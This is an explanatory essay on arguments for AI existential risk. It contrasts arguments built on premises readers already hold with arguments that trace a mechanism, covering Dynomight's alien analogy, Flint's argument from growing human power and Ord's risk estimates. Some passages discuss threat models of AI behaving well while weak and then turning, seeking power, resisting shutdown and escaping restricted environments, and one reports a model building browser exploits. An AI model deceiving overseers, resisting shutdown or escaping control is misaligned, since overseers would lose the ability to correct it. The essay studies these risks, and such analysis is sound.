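# Arguments for AI risk from shared premises and from specific mechanisms

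## What is the difference between arguing from shared premises and arguing from a mechanism?

Arguments for AI risk are arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could do very great harm. The most extreme harm they consider is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of these arguments concern superintelligence (ASI), an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, which does not exist yet. The arguments differ a good deal in what a reader must already believe to accept them. Some start from claims that most readers already hold and leave open how the harm would come about, while others trace the harm step by step.

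The same difference exists outside AI. Suppose a shopkeeper and an engineer both warn a town that its bridge is unsafe. The shopkeeper's reason is that lorries cross it all day and nobody has inspected it since it opened. The engineer's reason is that the bolts in the eastern span are corroding. The shopkeeper relies on things the town already believes, roughly that traffic wears bridges out and that an unchecked bridge may have unknown faults, but she cannot say what will break. The engineer can say what will break, but the town has to take on trust that the bolts are corroding, that they carry the load, and that the span would not hold without them. Replacing the bolts would resolve the engineer's complaint but not the shopkeeper's, since the bridge might also have a cracked pier. However, the shopkeeper has shown only that nobody has good grounds for calling the bridge safe, which is a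 weaker claim than that it will fall.

A **shared-premise argument** for AI risk uses only premises its intended readers already accept and includes no specific route to catastrophe. One example is the argument that the arrival of something much smarter than us would be worrying, as the arrival of smarter aliens would be. A **mechanism argument** for AI risk describes a specific causal route from advanced AI to catastrophe. One example is the argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and will end up taking it from humans.

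### Logical strength and persuasive force

Logicians call an argument valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. A valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, all golden things are time-travel devices, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If an engineer argues that a bridge will fall next week because of its bolts, she may be wrong about the bolts, and the bridge may fall next week anyway because of a pier. Similarly, refuting one argument for AI risk does not show that AI is safe.

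Arguments about the future seldom have premises that anyone can be sure of, so degrees matter more than a verdict of sound or unsound. In a good inductive argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains, the premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. A person's **credence** in a claim is the probability that she assigns to it. Someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8, to use the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. If P stands for the premises taken together and C for the conclusion, the credences of a consistent person satisfy

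credence in C = (credence in C if P is true × credence in P) + (credence in C if P is false × credence in not-P).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the town assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bolts corroding, 0.5 to the bridge failing within ten years if they are, and 0.1 to it failing in that time if they are not. The total probability of failure is 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46, nearly all of it from the engineer's argument. If the town mostly disbelieves her and lowers the probability of corrosion to 0.2, the total falls to 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, and almost half of that comes from the possibility that the bridge fails without corroding bolts.

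**Logical strength** covers the two numbers in the first bracket: how much support the premises give the conclusion, and how probable the premises are. **Persuasive force** is how much an argument changes its audience's opinion. The toaster argument is valid but has no persuasive force. Whether good arguments generally persuade people is largely an empirical question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the evidence is mixed. Good arguments often sway people in experiments, and a study of "Change My View", a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, suggests that facts and evidence can help there too. Other research finds that arguments do little to change beliefs that people treat as part of who they are, especially political and religious ones, though that research has its critics. People may or may not hold their views about AI in this way, and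 that could change if those views become party positions.

### Accepted by whom?

The idea of arguing from what people already believe goes back to Aristotle. In the *Topics*, he says that demonstration starts from premises that are true and primary, meaning that they need no support from anything else. Dialectical reasoning starts from *endoxa*, opinions accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the philosophers. Scholars disagree about how to understand this term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* reports that Terence Irwin takes *endoxa* to be common beliefs and Jonathan Barnes translates them as "reputable" opinions. The entry itself favours a more practical reading, that they are premises a given type of person will grant when asked. On this reading, a dialectician must be able to find premises from which the conclusion follows and know which of them that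 type of person will concede.

On any of these readings, a claim is accepted only relative to some group of people. Aristotle writes in *Rhetoric* that a statement is persuasive "because there is somebody whom it persuades". So calling a premise "already accepted" means little without saying who the readers are. A general audience may readily grant that something much smarter than humans would be dangerous, while a group of machine-learning engineers might first want to know what "smarter" means. The definition of a shared-premise argument includes the intended readers because the same text can fit the definition for one readership and not for another.

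The *Rhetoric* also describes two ways to lose an audience, and mechanism arguments risk both. Untrained listeners cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, and they will not accept a conclusion that depends on premises they do not generally believe. A speaker can also leave out familiar facts. Aristotle says that to show Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize, it is enough to say that he won at Olympia, because everybody knows what the prize is there. Shared-premise arguments are often short because readers fill in the rest, but nobody checks what they filled in. Two people can both accept the phrase "smarter than us" while one imagines a brilliant scientist and the other a faster search engine.

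People can also accept a premise that is false. Aristotle insisted that dialectic does not prove anything, and he studied arguments whose premises merely look acceptable. One argument of this kind says that you still have whatever you have not lost, and you have not lost horns, so you have horns. People agree to the first premise until they see what follows from it, and then notice that they never really believed it. For a shared-premise argument for AI risk to succeed, readers must still accept the premise after they see where it leads.

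### Two questions that are easy to run together

An argument's premises may be widely shared or disputed, and the argument may or may not describe a causal route to catastrophe. These properties are separate, and all four combinations exist. Writers tend to conflate them because the best-known routes to catastrophe do depend on disputed claims.

| | Describes a route to catastrophe | Describes no route |
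|---|---|---|
| **Premises widely accepted** | Some people will use powerful AI to do harm on purpose, as people have done with other powerful technologies. | The arrival of something much smarter than us would be worrying. |
| **Premises contested** | AI systems with almost any goal will seek power and take it from humans. | AI will bring more change in a short time than our species has ever seen, and change like that is hard to steer. |

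The misuse argument is a mechanism argument because it describes a route to harm, even though few readers would dispute its premises. But familiar premises may support only a modest conclusion. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) discusses misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values, none of which requires an AI with unintended aims. He judges that these risks are rarely existential in scale. A reader can therefore agree that criminals will misuse AI without agreeing that AI could end humanity.

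The bottom right-hand cell comes from a short essay, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*. The essay objects that arguments about extinction assume far too much, so it does not specify where the danger would come from. It concludes only that the change could possibly turn out very badly for human flourishing. Yet its opening premise is very large, because it compares the change to farming, writing and the industrial revolution. Plenty of people who would accept a particular story about computer viruses would reject that premise. An argument can leave out the mechanism and still assume a lot, and this one meets neither of the two definitions unless its readers already expect that much change.

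### The vocabulary of the mechanism arguments

**Misaligned AI** is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a system meant to make hospital patients healthier would be misaligned in a small way if it learned to discharge the sickest patients before anyone measured the results. The alignment problem is how to build systems that pursue the intended aims.

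The **orthogonality thesis** is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he thinks nothing about that skill rules out an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational, but argues that he could still be a superb planner.

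Bostrom adds some caveats, for example that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, not how likely developers are to build a machine with a strange or harmful goal, although Bostrom separately claims that simple goals like sand-counting would be easier to build in than human values. The thesis implies that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine becoming good just by being intelligent.

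**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different goals would want the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Even without a fear of death, the sand-counter has a reason to avoid being switched off, because counting sand takes time. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would not finish the count if it no longer cared about sand. Bostrom credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had written of "basic drives" in AI systems, but finds the word "drive" misleading, because nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, though most have good reasons to do it.

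Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, say that the exact force of these arguments is still under investigation. They point out that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without obliterating every other state. They also cite work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that some of the traditional arguments may fail within standard decision theory if one assumes total ignorance about the AI's goals. The argument that AI systems will seek power depends on several premises in addition to instrumental convergence.

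**Takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a sudden jump from fast but continuous progress, two things that people often confuse. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a year, through a series of slightly better systems, takeoff would be fast without any jump. The distinction matters because developers can learn from intermediate systems.

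### Which assumptions authors dropped, and when

Early arguments for AI risk relied heavily on a sudden leap in one system's capabilities. According to Adamczewski's analysis, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined this leap with the alignment problem as the source of risk and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. Without the leap, a single AI would have trouble getting so far ahead of every rival that nobody could stop it, and developers could hope to fix misalignment by trial and error. The leap also supports the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. If progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems attempt such a deception and get caught.

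Later in the 2010s, the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace made an argument that relied on the alignment problem but not on the leap. They argued that unless someone solves the problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy, human values will slowly lose their influence over what happens. Adamczewski notes that they seemed undecided about whether to call this an existential risk. One objection is that people could correct the misalignment early, while the systems are still weak. A reader of Adamczewski's piece replied that early misalignment may be easy to see but hard to fix, and that people will keep using a flawed system that is aligned enough to be useful.

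Once arguments for AI risk stopped relying on a fast takeoff, they depended more on the assumption that advanced AI would be an agent with goals. That assumption dates back at least to Omohundro's two 2008 papers on "basic drives". In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint (2021) tried to remove it too. He based his case for concern on the history of growing human power, and assumed nothing about agency or goals, the speed of takeoff, or whether there will be one powerful AI or many. In Flint's account, the field had stopped relying on fast takeoff because the situation looked worrying with or without it, and no one had needed to refute it. He expected the same to happen with goal-directedness, which would still be central to solving the alignment problem but unnecessary for showing that there is a problem.

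Flint was not the first to want an argument that assumes less. The reader who answered the objection to Christiano and Grace had also given a shared-premise argument as his main motivation, which was that AI will have a very large impact and that it is worth some effort to make the impact a good one.

Not everyone gave up the assumption of a sudden jump. *Continuity Assumptions* counts thirteen numbered points in one post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that depend significantly on discontinuity. It also warns that continuous progress would not guarantee safety. The dispute resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reports objections from several reviewers that the book takes for granted a break between human-level AI and superintelligence that keeps lessons from the first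 from applying to the second. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that alignment would fail even if progress were gradual.

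## Is comparing advanced AI to the arrival of smarter aliens a good argument?

In October 2025, a few weeks after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, the blogger Dynomight published *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*. The essay argues for concern about AI without relying on fast takeoff, the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. Dynomight asks readers to imagine a spaceship carrying thirty aliens to Earth. The aliens are physically weak, have no technology that humans lack, and reproduce at about the human rate, and no more ships are coming. But each has an IQ of 300, and Dynomight thinks this alone would make their arrival concerning.

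Dynomight then argues that AI with an IQ of 300 may arrive in the next few decades and nobody knows what it would be like, so people should think of it much as they would the aliens. Dynomight contrasts this short argument with a longer, more familiar one, in which AI takes off quickly and pursues dangerous subgoals, because alignment is difficult and the orthogonality thesis is true. The AI then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can contain it.

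In replies to readers, Dynomight said the aim was to find the scenario that needs the fewest assumptions and is hardest to dispute, even if it is not the most likely one. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can reject the longer argument at its first step and never consider the rest, whereas the alien argument includes no claim about takeoff. It also avoids jargon, which Linch (2026), in *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, lists among the faults of other attempts to explain the risk. But a spaceship full of aliens sounds like science fiction, which is another fault on the list. Linch thinks writers no longer need to sound like science fiction in 2026.

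### Older arguments from superior intelligence

*Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC radio lecture by Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mainly defends calling digital computers brains, but it also compares the danger of machines overtaking us with the danger of pigs or rats doing so. Turing said that a machine able to think might think better than we do, and that even if people kept such machines in their place by cutting the power at strategic moments, we would feel humbled as a species. Pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, he said, but people don't worry about that because these animals have lived beside us for a very long time without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

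Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. Here Turing started to describe a mechanism, and a listener could accept the remark about pigs but still doubt that machines would become cleverer by talking to each other.

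The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI to aliens in a 2014 newspaper article, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would just reply that they'd leave the lights on, but this was more or less how people were treating AI. Russell used the comparison again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), adding that superintelligent AI is much more likely to arrive than the aliens are, and that people have some say over it. Russell's aliens are superior in general, so a reader might worry about their weapons, whereas Dynomight's are weak and few, so the only thing to worry about is their intelligence.

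*Human Compatible* also discusses what Russell calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In a 2017 TED talk, Russell described this as a "queasy feeling" about making something smarter than your own species. He said the only thing anyone could do about the feeling was stop working on AI. He did not want to do that, so he asked what exactly would go wrong.

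The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked the same thing in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). His "second species" argument starts from the idea that humans control the world because intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs that were better at these things, and did not want to obey people, could leave humanity as only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo found this plausible but thought that it relied on vague concepts, so he broke it into four claims:

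- People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
- These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with human goals.
- They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo spelled the argument out, which made it a mechanism argument. Dynomight goes back to a short version that, as stated, needs no claim about what the AI's goals will be.

### Where the analogy carries the weight

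Written out in full, Dynomight's argument looks something like this:

1. If aliens with an IQ of 300 were about to arrive, that would be concerning.
2. AI with an IQ of 300 may arrive in the next few decades.
3. Nobody knows what such an AI would be like.
4. If nobody knows what such an AI would be like, people have the same reasons to be concerned about it as about the aliens.
5. So the possible arrival of such an AI is concerning.

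The fourth step is the analogy, and it doesn't follow from ignorance alone. Not knowing what is inside two sealed crates is no reason to think they contain the same thing. But ignorance may be much of what makes the aliens worrying. They could outwit us, nobody knows what they want, and it might be impossible to get rid of them if letting them land turned out to be a mistake. If those are the reasons for concern, all of them could apply to AI too.

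The worry might also come from films. In a discussion of the essay on the forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that people associate aliens with monsters and mass slaughter, and said that transferring those associations to something unrelated is not an argument. Another replied that the aliens might be benign, but asked whether anyone would stake humankind on that possibility. The first commenter said yes, and added that it did not matter because aliens are not AI.

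Even the first premise is disputed. *Could Extraterrestrials Really Invade Earth, and How?* reports Hawking's warning that aliens could devastate humanity if they learned of us and came here, but also that other experts on alien contact saw nothing to fear. One commenter in the frontpage thread accepted the analogy and considered the two risks roughly equal, but argued that nobody should take either seriously because nobody can prepare for something so unfamiliar.

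According to *Let's Talk About AI X-Risk*, writers in this field often stretch metaphors too far to be useful, and discussions turn vague because nobody understands intelligence well. One way to check whether the alien comparison has been stretched too far is to add a difference between AI and aliens to the story and see whether the story is still worrying.

### People build AI and train it on human writing

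Unlike the aliens in the comparison, AI is made by people. An opinion piece in the Daily Maverick (2024) calls AI our offspring, or "mind children". It also argues that halting AI development could leave humanity defenceless against an AI built by extraterrestrials.

If the thirty aliens instead hatched in a laboratory, where staff rewarded them for behaving well, the situation would be better than a spaceship arriving, because the staff could choose what to reward and could stop hatching more. But the staff would see only how the aliens behaved, and an alien might behave well for reasons that stop applying once it leaves the laboratory. The gorilla example also shows that being something's ancestor is not enough protection, although the gorillas' ancestors never tried to influence how humans turned out. How reassuring the difference is depends on how reliably training produces the aims developers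 intend, which is the alignment problem. Readers who think training is reliable will reject step 3, and answering them is hard without returning to the longer argument.

People can also study AI before it becomes dangerous. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* assumes that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones, and counts this as good news because researchers can develop and test safety techniques on current systems. The commenter who dismissed both risks said that humanity could prepare for the aliens if it had a blueprint of a related species with an IQ of 50. If *Six Thoughts* is right, AI developers have something better than a blueprint, because they have working systems to test. This seems to me the most serious of the differences, since it makes "nobody knows" an exaggeration.

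It leaves room for doubt about systems far more capable than today's, because lessons from weaker systems may not apply to them, as the dispute about sudden jumps showed.

Studying early systems is also easier if the later ones come slowly. A spaceship lands on a particular day, but *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which some humans stay smarter than AI for fifty years after it reaches the average human level. During that time people could work with AIs as equals and keep testing and reprogramming them. Thirty aliens who were slow-witted when they arrived and got slightly smarter each decade would be much less alarming. But the FAQ also describes faster takeoffs, and Dynomight's argument includes no assumption about takeoff speed.

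One commenter in the frontpage thread argued that the data language models are trained on pushes them towards something like a human mind, and that even their failures are amusingly humanlike. But a humanlike AI isn't necessarily safe. If the ship carried thirty humans with an IQ of 300 instead of aliens, many people would still want to know what they were planning.

The resemblance may also be superficial. Some writers picture a language model as a "shoggoth", an alien monster from horror fiction, wearing a human mask. A forum commenter called violet hour objects to reading this picture into *Simulators*, an influential post whose author wrote that GPT roleplays but did not think there was a roleplayer behind the mask. If there is no roleplayer, the alien comparison is misleading in a different way, because readers assume that aliens want things and make plans, but an AI could be extremely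 capable without wanting anything. The story therefore relies on an assumption about goals that is not among the numbered premises.

Another commenter suggested replacing the aliens with brilliant robots that obey whoever made them, and said the real danger would be their owners. That scenario is also worrying, but the risk is that the owners would misuse the robots.

### AI has an off switch

One frontpage commenter pointed out that people can easily terminate a computer program, but not an alien. In 1951, Turing had already thought of cutting the power. A switch that put the thirty aliens to sleep would certainly help, but people would have to notice that something was wrong, agree to use the switch, and reach it in time.

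Commenters gave several reasons why they might not. A very intelligent system could keep its operators from ever thinking they needed to turn it off. It might also run power grids or distribution networks by then, so that turning it off would damage the economy and kill people. One person objected that AI depends on chip factories, power stations and cables all over the world, and that a world war would finish it within months. The reply was that a collapse on that scale would kill most people too.

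Commenters in the thread also brought up GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI withdrew and then restored after users protested. A sceptic answered that players had persuaded the games company Blizzard to bring back the original *World of Warcraft*, which nobody considers superintelligent. That is a good reason not to treat the GPT-4o episode as evidence of a machine's cunning, but it also means that even an unintelligent product can be hard to withdraw if people like it. In both cases the company still controlled whether the product ran, so neither shows that an AI could stop its operators from shutting it down.

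Developers have considered that future AI systems might be able to resist shutdown. *The Problem* describes a danger level that the AI company Anthropic called ASL-4. One threshold Anthropic associated with this level was an AI that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. An off switch makes AI less worrying than the aliens only as long as AI systems can't do this.

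### "IQ 300" has no clear meaning

Test-makers usually scale IQ scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A score indicates how rare a result is in the population. If scores follow a bell curve, a score of 300 is (300 − 100) / 15 ≈ 13.3 standard deviations above the average. About one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach it, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. A commenter in the frontpage thread put the highest meaningful score for the present population at about 196.

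Another commenter suggested reading the number as "2x as smart as the smartest human". This has the same fault, because IQ has no zero point from which to measure "twice". Describing what the system can do works better than giving a number. Dynomight's wording includes "all human capabilities", so the premise could be that AI may arrive that is much better than the best humans at science, planning, persuasion and other skills. Aliens described this way are about as worrying, so the objection barely weakens the argument. But the argument becomes less simple, since readers can now ask which capabilities the AI would have and how anyone would measure them.

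### Thirty weak aliens

Some readers did not find the story frightening even when it included the aliens' IQ of 300. One commenter in the frontpage thread noted that there are only thirty aliens, with no better technology than ours, and that they don't reproduce much faster than we do. This commenter was not even worried about losing a job to them. Another pointed out that people with very high scores on intelligence tests often lead ordinary lives, and that clever people often start companies and fail to sell a cheap subscription.

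One objection to the comparison is that greater intelligence may not bring greater power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes the step from intelligence to power in its outline of the standard argument, which holds that AI's far greater intelligence would make power and resources easier for it to get than for humans. But greater intelligence does not always bring an advantage. A genius can do no better at noughts and crosses than a careful child. Business, politics and engineering are much more complicated, and cleverer people do gain an advantage in them, but nobody knows how far above the human level the advantage keeps growing. Humans also owe much of their power over gorillas to knowledge built up over many generations, though the aliens could presumably learn from human books.

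One commenter imagined the aliens ten years on, running the computer company Dell and undercutting every competitor with chips of their own design. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* makes a similar point with the roles reversed. Humans in a simulated universe are the smarter side, and they decode a message in the brightness of the stars, work out their simulators' physics and technology, and escape. A forum commenter called the story a poor analogy for AI risk but a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" (a story that prompts a gut reaction) for why very superhuman AI would be dangerous if misaligned. However, the humans in it are a whole advanced civilisation, so it gives limited support for fearing thirty individuals.

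Developers can copy an AI as many times as they have computers to run it, so AIs could multiply much faster than the aliens. One reader thought the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years, but expected the risk to grow as their population approached 100,000. Thirty aliens increasing by 2% a year, which is fast for humans, would number only about 1,600 after two centuries. To make the story match AI, one Hacker News commenter had somebody rich and powerful clone the aliens on an industrial scale, and the person who had found them harmless agreed that this was scarier.

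Dynomight agreed that reproduction makes the scenario more concerning, but did not want to add it because it would also increase the "surface area of disagreement". Some people might reply that AI will need enormous computing resources, and that there are physical limits on how quickly anyone can build more. Dynomight left out self-improvement for a similar reason. An AI with an IQ of 300 might appear only at the end of a long process of self-improvement, when it could not get much better without new hardware and human help.

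Leaving these things out loses the readers who aren't worried by thirty aliens. But copying doesn't have to be a premise, because readers who already find the aliens concerning don't need it. It can wait until a reader says the aliens are harmless because there are so few, which may not be true of AI. Then only that reader has to be persuaded about computing resources.

### Does everything depend on whether such an AI could appear?

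Dynomight conjectures that the second premise, that such an AI could arrive, is the crux of the whole dispute. On this view, nearly everyone who truly accepts that premise worries about it to some degree.

Part of the frontpage thread fits this conjecture. One commenter called the argument moot because current AI is "a fancy guessing algorithm", and others replied that the premise is about the next few decades. Another complained that people were confusing the probability that such an AI appears with the probability that it causes harm if it does. The person who put AI and aliens on the same level and dismissed both fits less easily, as does the reader who expected two centuries of mostly helpful aliens. If we say that these people do not *truly* accept the premise, it is hard to see what would count against the conjecture. The commenters also chose to take part, so the thread is poor evidence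 about people in general.

The discussion suggests that even a short argument can leave plenty to dispute. The commenters disagreed about IQ, off switches, cloning, the symbolism of aliens and who would control them. Several preferred to talk about jobs, climate change or the concentration of power in a few AI companies. The longer argument might have produced even more disagreement, but there is no matching discussion of it for comparison.

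Other readers accepted the premises. One commenter wrote that anyone who has watched an episode of *Star Trek* can see that AI smarter than us would carry some risk, and that the real disagreement is about how to respond. Another reader told Dynomight that everything carries some risk, so what matters is how large this one is, what it would cost to reduce it, and how it compares with other risks and with the benefits of AI. Dynomight replied that the argument is fine as an intellectual exercise, but agreed that anyone advocating particular policies has to make that comparison. Dynomight considers the risk quite large, and enough to justify spending significant resources on, but is unsure how best to spend them and says that the minimal argument does not imply any of this.

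## Does the history of growing human power give reason to worry about AI?

No aliens have ever arrived, so nobody can check the alien comparison against experience. But humans have gained a great deal of power over the last ten thousand years, and Flint bases his case for concern in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* on what happened as they did. He also asks whether anyone already has the problem under control, a question Dynomight's argument leaves open.

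### Flint's argument, step by step

Flint starts with the systems that already influence the future of life on Earth, such as finance, justice and government. All of them need humans as working parts. Without judges, lawyers and clerks, for example, nobody would serve a summons. A search engine can answer a single query without human help, but it would stop working if people didn't maintain its data centres, routers and power stations. Some machines, like the Curiosity rover on Mars, run alone for a while, but the rover affects the future only through the people who study its data.

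AI may give us the first powerful systems with no human parts. Flint thinks this justifies paying attention to AI, but not yet worrying about it. He compares it to finding an object in the solar system that looks nothing like a planet, moon or comet.

His standard is more demanding than it sounds. An AI that had replaced every lawyer in the country would still have human parts if it relied on electricians and chip-makers. Flint says only that systems without human parts may come soon, and then argues for concern roughly as follows:

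1. People seek power, so once they can build a powerful kind of system, they usually end up using it for their own goals.
2. People are good at improving things they can tinker with, such as aeroplanes and plumbing, but they have never been able to tinker with human minds. Every powerful system so far has therefore had parts that nobody could improve in this way. A system without human parts would have none.
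3. Humans will therefore gain power over years or decades, the usual pace of such improvements.
4. Past gains in human power raised existential risk, so by default this one will too.

People built nuclear weapons with much the same minds their ancestors had, so they can gain dangerous amounts of power without improving every part of a system. Step 2 works better as a reason to expect power to grow faster than it has before.

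Step 3 lets Flint avoid many disputes. Humans gain power first, whether they hold it for minutes before a self-improving AI takes it, for decades before losing it to a web of AI services, or for good. The AI could be an agent with goals, a set of automated factories, government offices and courts, or a computer emulation of a human mind, and people could tinker with every part of it. Many writers also argue that humans will later lose power, perhaps through gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of influence as AI replaces people), but Flint doesn't need that claim.

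But the historical evidence supports some of these cases better than others. If humans held the new power for only a few minutes, the record of what people do with power would hardly matter. The danger would come from humans losing that power, which requires a separate argument. Flint's case is strongest if humans stay in charge for years.

He also doesn't think that more power always brings more risk. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth, social influence and the ability to remake the physical world. This would go badly for most teenagers, but it might go well if the power came slowly and the teenager grew wiser along the way.

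### How much risk did human power add?

Flint leaves AI out when he says that existential risk has risen, since otherwise he would be assuming what he wants to show. He gives no figures, but in *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several causes over the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural causes (asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 |
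| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

AI is the largest entry, so leaving it out makes a big difference. The other human-made risks, from nuclear war down, add up to

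0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.033 + 0.033 + 0.02 ≈ 0.09,

or about 1 in 11. (Adding slightly overstates the total, because more than one catastrophe could happen. Multiplying the chances of escaping each one gives 8.7%.) That is about 900 times the natural risk. Ord counts "naturally" arising pandemics as human-made because farming, cities and travel affect them. Moving them to the natural side would halve the ratio.

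Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which is some evidence for the low estimate of natural extinction risk. If natural causes had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%. This reasoning has a weakness, because anyone able to make the calculation would look back on a history of survival, however high the risk had been.

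The human-made figures are mostly Ord's own judgement, and he warns that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were three times too high, the total would still be about 300 times the natural risk. The bigger difficulty for Flint is that most of the 9% comes from engineered pandemics and two catch-all entries, which largely concern technology that people are still developing. Forecasts about that technology are not evidence of what past gains in power did. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage come to about 0.3%, which is 30 times the natural risk. So on Ord's figures the history does support step 4, but with human-made risk closer to 30 times the natural risk than 900 times.

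### A single trend

Flint describes a ten-thousand-year trend in which risk rises with human power, but there is only one human history to draw it from. Farming, writing and the steam engine each made people much more powerful without directly making their extinction much more likely. Most of the risk on Ord's list appeared in 1945, with nuclear weapons, or later. A graph of the risk would look more like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise than a steady slope.

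A defender of Flint could reply that the risk appears when people have enough power to affect the whole planet at once, and that AI would add to that kind of power. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from two or three technologies rather than from ten thousand years of history.

Power also protects people. They have eradicated smallpox and may one day be able to deflect an asteroid. But Ord's figures suggest that protection against natural risks can help only a little. If AI removed every natural risk on his list, the century's total risk would fall by only 1 in 10,000. Cutting the risk from engineered pandemics from 1 in 30 to 1 in 31 would lower the total by about ten times as much. Whether AI makes people safer therefore depends mostly on whether it helps them defend against human-made dangers more than it helps them create new ones.

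### More of what produced nuclear and biological weapons

*The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* reaches a similar conclusion in fewer steps. It argues that nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change all came from human intelligence, and that AI would quickly supply far more intelligence, so people should expect more such dangers, sooner. Readers who already consider those three to be existential risks need to accept little else to reach the conclusion.

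The argument does depend on intelligence having been the main source of humanity's growing power, which the essay lists as an open question. People ten thousand years ago were presumably about as clever as we are, but they had no nuclear weapons because they lacked the physics and the industry. The first bombs took enormous factories as well as brilliant scientists. AI might speed up both the science and the building work, but experiments and construction still take time.

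Intelligence has also helped us develop vaccines and arms-control treaties, so more of it could mean more protection. The author accepts there is some reason to expect AI to favour defence, but finds it hard to be confident. Since intelligence has so far produced a poor balance between attack and defence, the author would be cautious about adding much more.

Recent work on software security gives examples on both sides. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and this defensive step can also help attackers. In an offline test, GLM 5.3 worked backwards from such fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without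 human input. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

OpenAI, on the other hand, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool that has since been updated. Defenders may also get a head start, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models were six or seven months before.

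None of this shows whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but people have to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine while the disease spreads.

*The bone-simple case* also describes how AI might go wrong. Training could produce self-interested systems with unexpected values, much as evolution produced us, and this could happen between two inspections. Someone watching all of evolution compressed into one lifetime could miss the step from the savannah to the internet during a short break. This is an argument from a specific mechanism, and the shorter argument does not depend on it.

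### Very rapid change is hard to steer

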